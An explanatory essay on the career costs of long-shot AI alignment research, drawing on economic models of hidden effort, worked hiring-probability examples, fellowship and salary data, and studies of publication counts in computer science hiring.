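# Career risk and career stage in long-shot AI alignment research

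## What is a long-shot bet in alignment research, and what does it put at risk?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Some definitions also include a system's goals and values. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most current work concerns behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Our priority research areas*, divides the problem into how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

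A long-shot bet is a research project with a low chance of success and a large payoff if it succeeds. Much alignment research is incremental, which means it extends known methods by small steps and usually yields a publishable result. Many projects fall in between, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing directions count as ambitious.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, offers many incremental projects. One of its standard tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a small neural network that describes a language model's internal activity as a mix of a few components from a large dictionary, in the hope that each component matches a concept people recognise. A researcher might change how the autoencoder learns so that it reproduces the model's activity more accurately with the same number of components. The researcher can use standard measurements to find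 out fairly quickly whether the change helps, then probably publish a paper if it does or try another change if it doesn't.

The search for a mathematical theory of agents, which would define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough for someone to measure them in an AI system, is a much longer shot. The mathematician Lionel Levine surveys the work so far in *Math for AI safety* (2026). One theorem in his survey, by Richens and Everitt, shows that if an agent keeps choosing nearly optimally while an experimenter alters parts of its environment, the experimenter can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the agent picks one of two medical treatments, and a hidden variable determines which of them works. The experimenter gradually changes how often the variable takes each value and notes where the agent switches treatments. At that point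 the two treatments must look equally good to the agent, which gives an equation the experimenter can solve for the agent's estimate of their effects.

That is progress, though well short of a full theory. The theorem applies only when the experimenter already knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and only to decisions that leave the relevant parts of the environment unchanged. An experimenter can't infer both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Levine doesn't estimate the odds of anyone reaching a full theory. Someone who tried could easily spend five years and end up with definitions that no engineer can use. If the attempt worked, developers might be able to check what an AI system is trying to achieve before they release it.

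### Why the work leaves so little to show

Legible output means results that an employer or funder outside the project can recognise and judge, such as papers, code or benchmarks. The autoencoder project produces legible output almost automatically. Work on unsettled foundational questions tends to produce illegible output, such as a notebook of abandoned definitions or a much better sense of why a problem is hard. A few years of such work can leave a researcher with a thin record, meaning few publications or other legible results for the time worked.

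Part of the reason is how such researchers spend their time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade attempting the hardest parts of alignment, advises newcomers to that work in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025). He tells them to take complete proposals for safe AI and find the fundamental reason each one cannot work. They should break five proposals, then perhaps invent one or two of their own and break those too, and they should do five or ten times as much of this as comes naturally. A researcher may learn a great deal from a year of this work and still have nothing to submit to a conference.

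The other part is that nobody has settled the questions. Benson-Tilsen warns readers that there is no list of the real problems to look up. An outsider can judge the autoencoder by comparing two numbers, but judging a new account of what a "value" is requires understanding the confusion it is meant to clear up, and few people have put in the time.

The mathematical theory of agents is one of the more legible long shots, because a referee can check a proof. Each part of Levine's survey includes open problems meant for mathematicians with no experience in AI safety. Anyone who solved one would have a theorem to publish, even if the larger theory was never completed. But Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers who confine themselves to "nice, empirical, mathematical things" end up searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is.

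John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, illustrates the effect on careers with two imaginary newcomers who each get a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is so hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to tackle it, and moves to another field. Alternatively, she burns out, or her funders notice the lack of output and stop funding her. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he keeps working and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks this kind of selection has shaped most of the field. He doesn't count how many real researchers fit either pattern, and he grants that the same selection would occur if the easy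 problems were the right ones to work on.

"Legible" has other uses in the field. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release while the problem remains open. A researcher can spend three years on a problem that is legible in this sense and still have no legible output. Levine applies the word to AI systems whose inner workings researchers can understand.

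Benson-Tilsen writes that the most important problems in foundational work tend to be illegible, so the people who work on them will on average get less funding, mentorship and political influence, and fewer research positions and collaborators. He says there are some compensations, such as more interesting colleagues, and that researchers can make up part of the difference by doing more legible work on the side. He also advises against sacrifice for its own sake and recommends keeping a line of retreat open. In his view, people who find the sacrifice too great do better to say so than to take a loosely related job and pretend that it addresses the hard part. This is one experienced person's testimony, and he says that he gives his advice without evidence or justification.

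### Who pays, and who judges the result

How much that price hurts depends on where a researcher stands when they start.

Students and fellows live on stipends. A university usually pays a doctoral student, directly or out of a supervisor's grant. The student's next employer will look at their papers and their supervisor's letter. Fellowships are shorter than doctorates. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with established researchers, offers its winter 2027 fellows $19,200 plus free housing and food. It selects them through references, tests and the judgement of mentors, who often set their own work tests. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows who show strong research potential can apply for another six to twelve months of funding, and about 80% of recent applicants got it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, advertised its 2026 fellowships at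 $3,850 a week for four months, with the goal of producing a public output such as a paper. Over 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers, and over 40% received a full-time offer.

Anthropic fellows have four months, which is very little time for a long shot, and a fellow who attempts one risks being in the minority with no paper just as the company decides whom to hire. How much that matters is hard to say, because Anthropic does not report offers separately for fellows with and without a paper. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it likewise does not separate those who chose safe projects from those who attempted long shots.

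Companies and nonprofits pay their researchers a salary and have a large say in what they work on. In early 2026 Anthropic advertised a research engineering post on its alignment team in London at £250,000 to £270,000 a year. It asked for significant engineering or machine learning experience and some experience with empirical AI research. It counted authorship of papers as an advantage but didn't require formal credentials. It also wanted people who prefer "fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts", which is a poor match for someone who has just spent three years working alone on a theory. Nonprofits can look for something different. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks mainly for a strong theoretical background and treats machine learning experience as a bonus. Most of its researchers first join as visitors, typically for ten weeks. This gives ARC time to see how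 they think, which must help applicants with thin CVs.

Tenured professors hold permanent academic posts, which universities grant after a trial period of several years, and they keep their salaries when a project fails. They still have to win money for students, equipment and time away from teaching, and funders consider an applicant's past publications alongside the proposal. One funder is the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with backing from the UK AI Security Institute and others. It offers up to £1 million to researchers from many disciplines. In its first round it gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000.

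Independent researchers work without an employer, usually on grants or savings. They watch their runway, the number of months they can live on that money without new income. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports independent study and career transitions. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a new fund that also accepts applications from individuals. The next funder or company they apply to will want to know what the last grant produced.

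### What a failed bet costs

If a researcher spends three years on a long shot and it fails, they lose time they could have spent learning other skills or finishing work that succeeded. The loss is rarely total, since they may now know why a whole family of ideas cannot work, which may inform their next project.

A long-shot bet also puts evidence of ability at risk. Three years of incremental work would probably have left papers or code that a stranger could assess. After the failed bet, the researcher may be just as capable, or more so, but have no way to show it. Wentworth's Alice is in this position because nothing on her CV shows that she judged her problem correctly.

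A long-shot bet can also cost a researcher income, through both the pay given up during the project and any gap or lower salary afterwards. Someone who could have had Anthropic's London post but lives on a grant of, say, £60,000 a year gives up at least £570,000 in salary over three years. The loss may be close to nothing for someone who had no such offer.

These losses can occur separately. A tenured professor whose project fails loses years of work but little or no salary. A fellow loses only a few months, but the lack of a paper may keep them from getting a job. Someone with substantial savings can go without pay for a long time and still end up with little work to show an employer.

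A project can also succeed and harm its author as much as failure would. For example, a researcher might find the right definition of a goal while the dozen people able to recognise it are busy with their own theories. Something like this may already happen. Benson-Tilsen complains that when the few people who study the important questions share what they have learned, others do not build on it. Sometimes, though, others can easily recognise what a failure has shown. The proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goals and its beliefs is bad news for anyone who hoped to infer both that way, but it is a publishable result. A researcher whose idea was wrong needs some way to absorb the loss, while one whose idea was right needs a competent judge, but for now the two may look identical on the job market.

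People who agree that somebody should make these bets still disagree about who. One answer is tenured and senior researchers, who have a secure salary or an established record to fall back on. Others would look to newcomers, who give up smaller salaries and have decades left in which to use a success or recover from a failure. A case can also be made for people with savings, whatever their age, and for independent researchers, who have no manager to stop them. These answers all consider how well someone could withstand failure, which is separate from whether they could succeed. Wentworth puts the skill needed to make progress on the hardest problems at about the level of a physics postdoc, which would rule out most undergraduates however little they have to lose.

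## Why is a failed bet hard to tell from poor work?

Someone who spent three years on a very hard problem can end up with the same CV as someone who did very little in that time. Both can say they tried something ambitious that failed, and an employer who wasn't there can't easily check.

Economists call this a hidden-action problem because those who reward work see its results but not the effort or risk behind it. A car insurer, for example, sees the accident but not how carefully the customer was driving. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) applies the idea to research. A project may fail because the idea was risky or because the researcher was lazy, so rewards that discourage laziness also discourage risk.

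### How the model works

Each researcher in the model runs one study and chooses its risk and their effort in advance. Risk (r) is the chance that the study yields nothing publishable even at full effort. Effort (e) runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full effort. The study produces a result of value v, which is zero if nobody would publish it. Riskier studies fail more often but are worth more on average when they succeed. Working harder always improves the odds of a good result, but effort is a burden on the researcher, and each additional bit adds more burden than the last, while risk adds none in itself.

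The researcher's peers, acting through hiring committees, prizes and grant panels, see only v. Gross and Bergstrom treat these peers as a single scientific community that gives each researcher a reward w(v), combining money, jobs and prestige. A better result can't earn less than a worse one, and the community can't hand out more than the public pays it. That payment depends on how much science the community produces. Researchers are averse to income risk, so a loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps. They choose r and e to maximize the satisfaction they expect from the reward, minus the burden of the effort.

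If the community could observe both how hard researchers work and how much risk they take, it would pay the same to everyone who did the agreed work, whatever the result, and any of them with nothing to show would clearly have been unlucky. Observing effort alone would be enough. The community could then pay all hard workers equally, and because a failed study wouldn't reduce their pay, they would have no reason to avoid risk.

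Equal pay doesn't work when the community can't see effort, because researchers could collect it for doing nothing. The community has to pay more to those who publish than to those who don't. But researchers on risky projects are the most likely to end up with nothing to publish, so this premium pushes them towards safe projects. Paying far more for major results than for minor ones makes risky projects worthwhile again, but it also makes incomes more uneven, which researchers dislike.

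### A worked example

In the paper's simplest example, effort affects only whether a study succeeds. The chance of a publishable result is e × (1 − r), where e is effort and r is risk. Publishable results are worth r on average; many are worth little and a few are worth a lot. A researcher therefore produces e × r × (1 − r) on average, which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and a risk of one half. A researcher gets satisfaction √w from a reward of w, and effort reduces satisfaction by 0.1 × e². The community's total budget for rewards equals the value of what it produces.

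Gross and Bergstrom use a computer to find the best reward schemes, but their formulas are simple enough to test a few crude schemes by hand. Equal pay for everyone produces no effort and no science. A fixed prize for any publication is no better, because risk only lowers the chance of winning it. Researchers therefore choose no risk (r = 0), where results are worth nothing.

Suppose instead that the community pays each researcher exactly what their result is worth. Expected satisfaction is then proportional to (1 − r) × √r, which peaks at a risk of one third. Average output is 0.22, and the researcher's payoff, after a deduction for effort, is 0.24. To raise the risk researchers choose to one half, the community could pay the square of a result's value, so a result twice as good earns four times as much. Output rises to the full 0.25, but the payoff drops to 0.15 because much more of the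 money goes to a few people. If the community could see effort, everyone could work at full effort with a risk of one half, be paid 0.25 each and have a payoff of 0.4.

Gross and Bergstrom calculate that the scheme that leaves researchers best off yields an output of about 0.203, roughly a fifth below the maximum of 0.25. An imaginary planner who puts scientific output first and researchers' welfare second would choose a scheme that reaches the maximum. An earlier draft of their paper gives an output of only 0.174 for the researchers' own scheme in a richer version of the example, where effort also makes publishable results more valuable.

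All these figures come from invented formulas, so they don't show how large the effect is in a real field. Gross and Bergstrom have proved the effect's direction only for the simpler version. They expect it to hold more widely but can't rule out exceptions.

### Why researchers don't choose bolder rewards

Researchers could adopt the planner's scheme themselves, since they run the hiring committees and grant panels. In the model, they don't, because the scheme would leave them worse off, with too many of them working hard and getting almost nothing.

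Another option is to make effort visible. In an interview with Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, Bergstrom says that scientists might have more security and take more risks if they billed for their hours, as lawyers do. But most academics would hate this, including Bergstrom, who told Musser, "I don't want anybody looking over my shoulder and counting face time."

A real planner can't easily step in either, because judging which discoveries matter takes close knowledge of the field, so whoever held the money would have to ask the researchers. The large philanthropic funders in alignment probably face a similar problem. They could pay lavishly for breakthroughs and little for anything else, but they would still need alignment researchers to tell them what counts as a breakthrough. Many applicants would also presumably take a salary in industry instead.

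Gross and Bergstrom use the model to explain why funders set up programmes for high-risk research and then ask applicants what their previous grants produced, which otherwise looks hypocritical. Asking about past results discourages risk, but a funder that can verify only outputs may have no better way to discourage idleness.

### What a blank record tells an employer

The model assumes that all researchers are identical, so its evaluators are uncertain only about effort and risk. Real employers also want to know how good a candidate is. Some invented numbers illustrate how much they can learn from a blank record, meaning a CV with no result from the project.

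Suppose half of all candidates are strong and half are weak. On safe projects, 10% of strong candidates and 50% of weak ones end with no result. On long shots, 80% of strong candidates and 95% of weak ones do. Take 100 candidates of each kind and count the blanks:

| What the employer knows | Strong candidates with a blank | Weak candidates with a blank | Chance that a candidate with a blank is strong |
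| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The project was safe | 10 | 50 | 10 / 60 = 17% |
| The project was a long shot | 80 | 95 | 80 / 175 = 46% |
| Only that a fifth of candidates took long shots | 24 | 59 | 24 / 83 = 29% |

The bottom row combines the other two. Of the 100 strong candidates, 8 of the 80 who took safe projects failed, as did 16 of the 20 who took long shots, for a total of 24 failures. Among the weak candidates, 40 failed on safe projects and 19 on long shots, for a total of 59.

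Before the project, an employer would have put any candidate's chance of being strong at 50%. Failing at a safe project counts heavily against a candidate because strong people rarely do it, but failing at a long shot counts for little because nearly everyone does. If the candidate can't prove which kind of project it was, the employer's estimate drops to 29%. If the candidate can prove it was a long shot, the estimate drops only to 46%, so credible evidence avoids about four fifths of the loss.

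The evidence has to cover effort as well as risk. The table assumes that every candidate did the work, but someone who did nothing for three years would also have a blank and could also describe an ambitious project. The employer's estimate also depends on who chooses long shots. Suppose weak candidates like them as an excuse, so that 30% of weak candidates take one but only 10% of strong candidates do. An employer who knows that the project was a long shot should then put the chance that a candidate with a blank is strong at 22%. If the proportions are reversed, the chance is 72%, which is higher than before the project began.

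Even with proof, a candidate whose bet failed has a 46% chance of being strong. A candidate who finished a safe project has a 64% chance (90 of the 140 who finish one are strong), so an employer with one post and no other information would choose that candidate.

The damage comes mostly from the employer not knowing which kind of project failed. A long shot succeeds for 20% of strong candidates and 5% of weak ones, so a success raises the employer's estimate of the chance that a candidate is strong from 50% to 80%. If the employer always knows what kind of project it was, a failed long shot lowers the estimate to 46%, and the average over successes and failures stays at 50%. If the employer recognises a successful long shot but can't tell a failed one from a failed safe project, the estimate averages 35% for people who take long shots and 54% for people who take safe projects.

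In the theoretical model in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025), concern for reputation doesn't by itself make people cautious if others can see a risky choice, and successes and failures are equally likely to stay on the record. People do become cautious if each further gain in reputation is worth less than the last, or if failures tend to vanish from the record. Lukyanov proposes keeping failures on the record, for example through Registered Reports, which are articles that a journal agrees to publish based on the study's design, before anyone knows the result. His model predicts that researchers with high reputations would respond most, though he has no data yet. Gross and Bergstrom expect such schemes to do more for surveys, clinical trials and replications than for mathematical or theoretical work. That would leave out long shots like the mathematical theory of agents,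 where researchers often can't say in advance what the finished study would look like.

The employer's guess also depends on how common long shots are. If half of all candidates took them, an unexplained blank would leave a candidate at 38%. If only one in twenty did, the figure would be about 21%. So when few people take long shots, employers judge those who fail more harshly, which gives others a reason not to try. *Entrepreneurial Risk Choice* (2010), a working paper on bank lending, describes a similar trap. In its account, a market can settle into either of two patterns when banks can't fully see how risky an entrepreneur's past projects were. In one, entrepreneurs play safe and can't borrow again after a failure. In the other, they take large risks and banks keep lending to them after some number of failures.

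### Can alignment employers see the effort?

Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that a scientist's colleagues can see who works hard, but they assume that the wider community decides careers instead. That community judges scientists by their CVs, which list papers but "not hours worked or risky undertakings gone bust". They argue that even a scientist's boss mostly follows the community's opinion of the scientist's output.

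The premise looks doubtful in alignment, which is a much smaller field. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. In hiring, they gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. They have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire does serious harm. A mentor the employer trusts can vouch that a candidate worked hard for two years on a difficult idea and dropped it for a good reason, which in the invented example would move the candidate from 29% to nearly 46%. However, these findings are the interviewer's impressions of what employers say they do, and nobody has checked them against a list of who got hired.

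A researcher also needs someone to watch their work, and people on long shots often don't have that. An independent researcher may go a year without anyone reading their notes. Fellows have mentors, but some employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently, as a long shot requires, or merely does well under close supervision. The referee must also be someone the employer already trusts. Employers largely discounted ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant", so even an accurate letter may not help a mathematician who enters the field from outside.

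Relying on personal knowledge also gets harder as the field grows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives an expected total of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates from the field's fellowships in 2026 alone, and no employer can know all the graduates' mentors. Some of those whom MATS Research interviewed wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. That would at least let strangers compare the evidence. Someone planning a long shot could create a similar record by sending a respected researcher a few pages every month on what they tried and why they gave it up. This takes little effort, but it's too late to start once the project has failed.

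Even an employer who can see a researcher's effort may not judge it fairly. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, ran an experiment in which some participants judged the work of others. The judges could see exactly how much effort each person had made, but luck still affected their judgments. Using independent third parties as judges didn't help. When judges could choose whether to learn about luck, they didn't avoid the information that biased them. This was a laboratory experiment and the judges weren't hiring anyone, but it suggests that a researcher whose bet failed will be judged somewhat more harshly for it, even by an employer who knows how hard they worked.

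The model also gives each researcher only one study, while real researchers can mix risky projects with safe ones, change course halfway, or rescue something publishable from a failure. They also build up a record, which makes a failure less damaging. With the invented numbers, if a fifth of researchers take long shots, an unexplained blank lowers an employer's confidence that a researcher is strong from 90% to about 79% when earlier work has already impressed the employer. For a newcomer, it lowers that confidence from 50% to 29%. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that differences in ability and career stage would complicate their results, and they leave both for later work.

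### When bold researchers train the next generation

A field can also become more or less cautious without anyone changing their mind, if bold and cautious researchers differ in how many of their students get jobs. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates this with 100 labs, each equally likely to start out safe or risky. Every safe lab succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit per success. A success at a risky lab earns 2 to 20 units, depending on the simulation. Each risky lab has its own success rate, always well below 80%, and between a quarter and half of them never succeed at all. After each round of research, the oldest lab in a random sample closes, and the lab with the most credit in another random sample produces a student, who opens a new lab of the same type.

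Risky labs can spread even when they earn less credit on average than safe labs. In one set of simulations, a risky lab could expect 0.5 units of credit per round and a safe lab 0.8, yet the two types took over equally often. Most risky labs earn little, but the best few earn more than any safe lab, and the labs at the very top place the students. Risky labs take over more often when O'Connor enlarges the samples, so that a lab has to beat more rivals to place a student. This runs against the common view that a tough job market makes scientists cautious.

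Fierce competition may change individual choices in the same direction. Musser reports that Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe, until one told him that the chances of winning were so low that aggressive gambling made sense. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a prediction from economic theory that people in winner-take-all contests will choose the greatest possible risk and make no effort at all. In one experiment, however, participants did not choose the highest risk on offer. In another, people of low ability were more likely to gamble, but only when the task was simple. If weaker researchers do gamble more, employers have some reason to distrust a failed long shot, as in the version of the hiring example where proof of a failed long shot left the candidate at 22%.

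O'Connor's result reverses when success at risky science is hard to repeat. A student of someone who documents salamander ecology can document more of it, but a student of Einstein can't count on finding another theory like relativity. In the simulations, she varies the chance that a risky lab's student inherits the adviser's success rate. Risky labs tend to take over when that chance is high, but safe labs usually do when it's low, because a star's students then do no better than other scientists who take risks. She offers this as a way a field could become cautious, and doesn't claim that any real field did so for this reason.

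Alignment is competitive, and many of its fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. But the labs in O'Connor's model compete on credit accumulated over a whole career, and she warns that the model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly if they want a job. A fellow with four months to impress an employer feels that pressure strongly. Success on a long-shot alignment problem is probably hard to pass on, too. A mentor who has made sparse autoencoders more accurate can teach a fellow the method in a few months, and the fellow can use it on the next model. Someone who worked out what it means for an AI system to have a goal could teach students the definition, but the students would still have to find their own hard problem and would have no better odds than anyone else.

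## How much do publication counts matter in hiring?

Employers can count a researcher's papers even if they have never seen the researcher work. Three years on a failed long-shot project may add no papers, and how much this hurts depends on where the researcher applies next. Universities give papers a lot of weight in hiring. Companies vary, and alignment employers seem to care more about tests, code and recommendations from people they trust.

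### University posts in computer science

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the leading conferences review papers about as strictly as good journals do. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists, says that someone who wants an international career must aim for papers at conferences in the top two grades of the CORE ranking, preferably as first author (usually the person who did most of the work). The Technion in Israel won't let doctoral students defend a thesis until they have a first-author paper at a top-grade conference, so a student there whose long shot failed would need a second project to graduate.

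Employers hiring for later career stages ask for similar things. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore advertised for postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) to start in March 2026. It preferred candidates with a strong publication record at top AI conferences or journals, ideally in the project's four areas.

The official advice in North America is to judge the quality and impact of a candidate's work instead of its volume. It comes from *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 departments, laboratories and companies. But Amato and colleagues acknowledge that counting has increased. Computing has grown so broad, and its researchers publish so much, that colleagues can't always read a candidate's work critically. Committees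 can also look at where the papers appeared. Amato and colleagues call this useful but not definitive, because good conferences publish some minor papers and lesser ones publish some excellent ones.

Two studies of faculty hiring compare the importance of publication counts with that of the prestige of a candidate's doctoral department. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, used records of 2,659 professors who got their first faculty job in the United States or Canada between 1970 and 2011. Their model assigns each year's new hires to that year's vacancies, and they measured its error by comparing the rank of each person's simulated department with that of the real one. They added one fact about the candidates at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most. The first was the gap in prestige between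 the doctoral department and the hiring department, and the second was the number of papers, adjusted for subfield.

In the wider hiring data behind the study, only about 12% of people got a job at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them. The figure is low partly because the ranking orders departments to make upward moves as rare as possible. But no ordering could make them that rare if departments hired without regard to prestige.

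Way and colleagues found that having been a postdoc did little for candidates beyond giving them time to publish more. By that logic, two extra years on a project with no papers wouldn't have helped much. Candidates with few papers now also compete with more people who have had extra years to publish. According to Amato and colleagues, 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had been postdocs, up from 15% in 2018.

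In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) use more recent data on 1,974 people who started their first faculty job in the United States between 2010 and 2020. They trained several kinds of model on people hired up to 2017, then tried to predict which later hires went to a top-ten department. Their score is the share of predicted top-ten hires who really were top-ten hires, averaged as the predictions expand to include more of the real ones. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.222, the share of hires who went to the top ten.

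| Information given to the model | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| None (random guessing) | 0.222 |
| Rank of the doctoral department | 0.345 |
| Publication record | 0.406 |
| Both | 0.424 |
| Both, plus the candidate's place in the co-authorship network | 0.458 |

Dies and colleagues found that publication records predicted a job in a top-ten department better than the rank of the doctoral department did. For the top 20 and wider groups, doctoral rank was generally the better predictor. A degree from a famous department may therefore make up for a thin record in much of the market, though less so at the very top.

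These scores don't isolate the effect of one more paper, because the "publication record" in the models also includes the share of first-author papers and the number written with professors at leading departments. Dies and colleagues suspect that co-authors matter partly because they write recommendation letters, which the data don't include. If they are right, someone who spends three years alone on a theory misses out on potential referees as well as papers.

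Both studies also leave out everyone who failed to get a faculty job, including researchers whose long shots produced no papers, so they may well understate how much papers matter for getting any post at all. The job market has also tightened. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* shows 6.6% fewer assistant professors in 2025 than in 2024, although the number was still 20% above its 2020 level and departments planned to hire more. In the 2024–25 academic year, many top departments froze hiring or changed their priorities partway through the season, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department.

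### Machine learning companies

Companies ask for a wider mix of qualifications. The jobs page for exhibitors and other employers at NeurIPS (2025), a major machine learning conference, gives a sample. Jump Trading, a financial firm offering research scientists a base salary of about $300,000, wanted a strong publication record at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or similar conferences "and/or contributions to open-source AI research". Horizon Robotics, which makes driving software, wanted a doctorate or something close to it, and a record of developing new ideas and making them work. Its listing mentioned conferences only as places where the new researcher might later present results. Avride, a self-driving company, asked machine learning engineers for at least five years of experience and the ability to turn complex papers into engineering plans, but not for papers of their own.

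Several companies that recruited through a research conference didn't ask for publications in their adverts, which is notable because such companies are presumably among those that care most about them. But an advert doesn't show how an employer chooses among applicants, and these companies may still prefer people with more papers. The faculty studies don't settle this because they cover only professors.

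Jump Trading's "and/or" could matter to a researcher whose long-shot project failed. Someone who tried to build a new kind of interpretability tool might have written code that others can use, even if the tool never did what they hoped. A failed attempt at a mathematical theory of agents would leave the firm much less to look at.

### Safety teams at AI companies

Anthropic's alignment post in London, described earlier, required engineering or machine learning experience and listed papers as an advantage. For an applicant who has spent the last three years on theory, having no papers may therefore matter less than having no recent experience of building or running experiments. This is only one post, and employers could well give publications more weight for a more senior research role.

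Papers aren't enough on their own either. If the true figures for Anthropic's earlier fellows are close to the thresholds it gave (80% with a paper, 40% with a full-time offer), at least 40 in every 100 had a paper but no offer. Some may not have wanted a job at Anthropic, but the company had also watched each fellow work for four months, which gave it far better evidence than a paper on a CV.

The employers MATS Research interviewed likewise valued personal knowledge of a candidate more than publications. But a researcher from outside the field has nobody to vouch for them, so a good paper may be their only way to get a stranger's attention.

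### Nonprofits and fellowships

Small safety nonprofits often hire people to do both research and engineering, so their hiring tests include coding. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a research lead at the nonprofit Timaeus advises applicants to practise standard coding puzzles until they can reliably solve medium-difficulty ones in under half an hour. The writer accepts that these puzzles differ from the daily work. Employers use them because they know little about an applicant, and because a bad hire harms them more than rejecting a good candidate.

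The same advice describes how to build a record from nothing. An applicant picks an open problem that looks like a weekend's work, though it will probably take longer, then writes up the result and puts the code online. They use that work to win a fellowship or grant, then use what they produce there to apply for something bigger. One of the writer's blog posts was fairly influential in getting them hired. Someone whose long shot has failed could follow the same steps and have something to show within a few months, much faster than rebuilding a publication record for a university committee.

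The advice is for people who want to run experiments on AI models, and it comes from one person with experience of small organisations. Theoretical groups look for other evidence; for example, the Alignment Research Center uses visiting periods.

Getting a first fellowship is hard whatever the criteria, and those who succeed will compete for jobs with the 2,000 or more other fellows expected to graduate in 2026. When a fellowship accepts fewer than 3% of applicants, as many do, rejection is weak evidence about ability. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a one in four chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. The chance is lower when programmes use similar criteria, because they tend to reject the same people.

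With so many applicants, selectors may also be tempted to count papers. Suppose a fellowship has 2,000 applicants for 50 places. Spending ten minutes on each application would take one person about 333 hours, or more than eight full working weeks. A selector can count an applicant's papers or check the score on a computer-marked coding test in seconds, but an expert needs an afternoon to read twelve pages about why an approach to alignment can't work. A programme may therefore reject the applicant who wrote those pages before anyone reads them, even if it would have valued them.

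### What a count can and cannot show

Several first-author papers at selective conferences are hard to get without sustained work, so they reassure employers who might suspect a candidate with no papers of having been idle. They also show that the candidate can finish a project and persuade reviewers that it matters.

A publication count also depends on the size of the projects a researcher chooses, so equally able researchers can have very different counts. Suppose a researcher spends three years on six half-year projects, each with a 70% chance of producing a paper. An equally able colleague spends the same three years on one long shot with a 15% chance. The first researcher can expect about four papers and will almost certainly have at least one. The second has an 85% chance of having none.

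Researchers who make the same choice can still end up with different publication counts because of luck. If many equally able researchers all took the six small projects, about a quarter would finish with three papers or fewer, and about two fifths would finish with five or six. A committee that treated those counts as measures of talent would misjudge many of these researchers.

Co-authorship can raise a count without anyone doing more research. If four colleagues each lead one paper a year and put all four names on every paper, each gains four papers a year. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) compares authors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon with the rest of the field. The most prolific 1% at those universities publish more than their counterparts elsewhere by writing with more people. Below that level, productivity is similar. Employers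 who ask for first-author papers avoid most of this problem but undervalue people who do essential work on projects others lead.

Publication counts leave out failed attempts. Amato and colleagues define a scholarly contribution broadly enough to include new theoretical insights, and a good explanation of why a family of ideas can't work seems to qualify. But someone has to read the explanation and agree that it is good. Musser writes that even the most forgiving colleagues will prefer a paper to a story about a risk that didn't work out.

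On one view, luck plays an even larger part in faculty hiring. For each person who gets a post, perhaps five others were at least as able and had equally promising research. They missed out because the risky part of their project didn't work in a compelling way, or because they were worse at selling it. The figure of five is only an impression from biological engineering, and computer science may differ.

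The prediction study can't confirm or refute this. Even the best model in the table above is far from perfect, which could be because luck decided many appointments or because committees relied on letters, interviews and the needs of particular subfields, none of which were in the model's data. Testing the claim would require comparing successful candidates with the rivals they beat, but both faculty studies include only the successful ones.

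If the argument is right, long shots are both more attractive and more dangerous. A department that wants one striking result may prefer someone whose gamble paid off to someone with six competent small papers. People who took the same gamble and failed have nothing comparable to show. How much this hurts their careers depends on how other employers judge them, and employers who count papers will rate them poorly.

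### How AI is changing the signal

A much-discussed study seems to show that AI has already greatly increased the number of papers scientists publish. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

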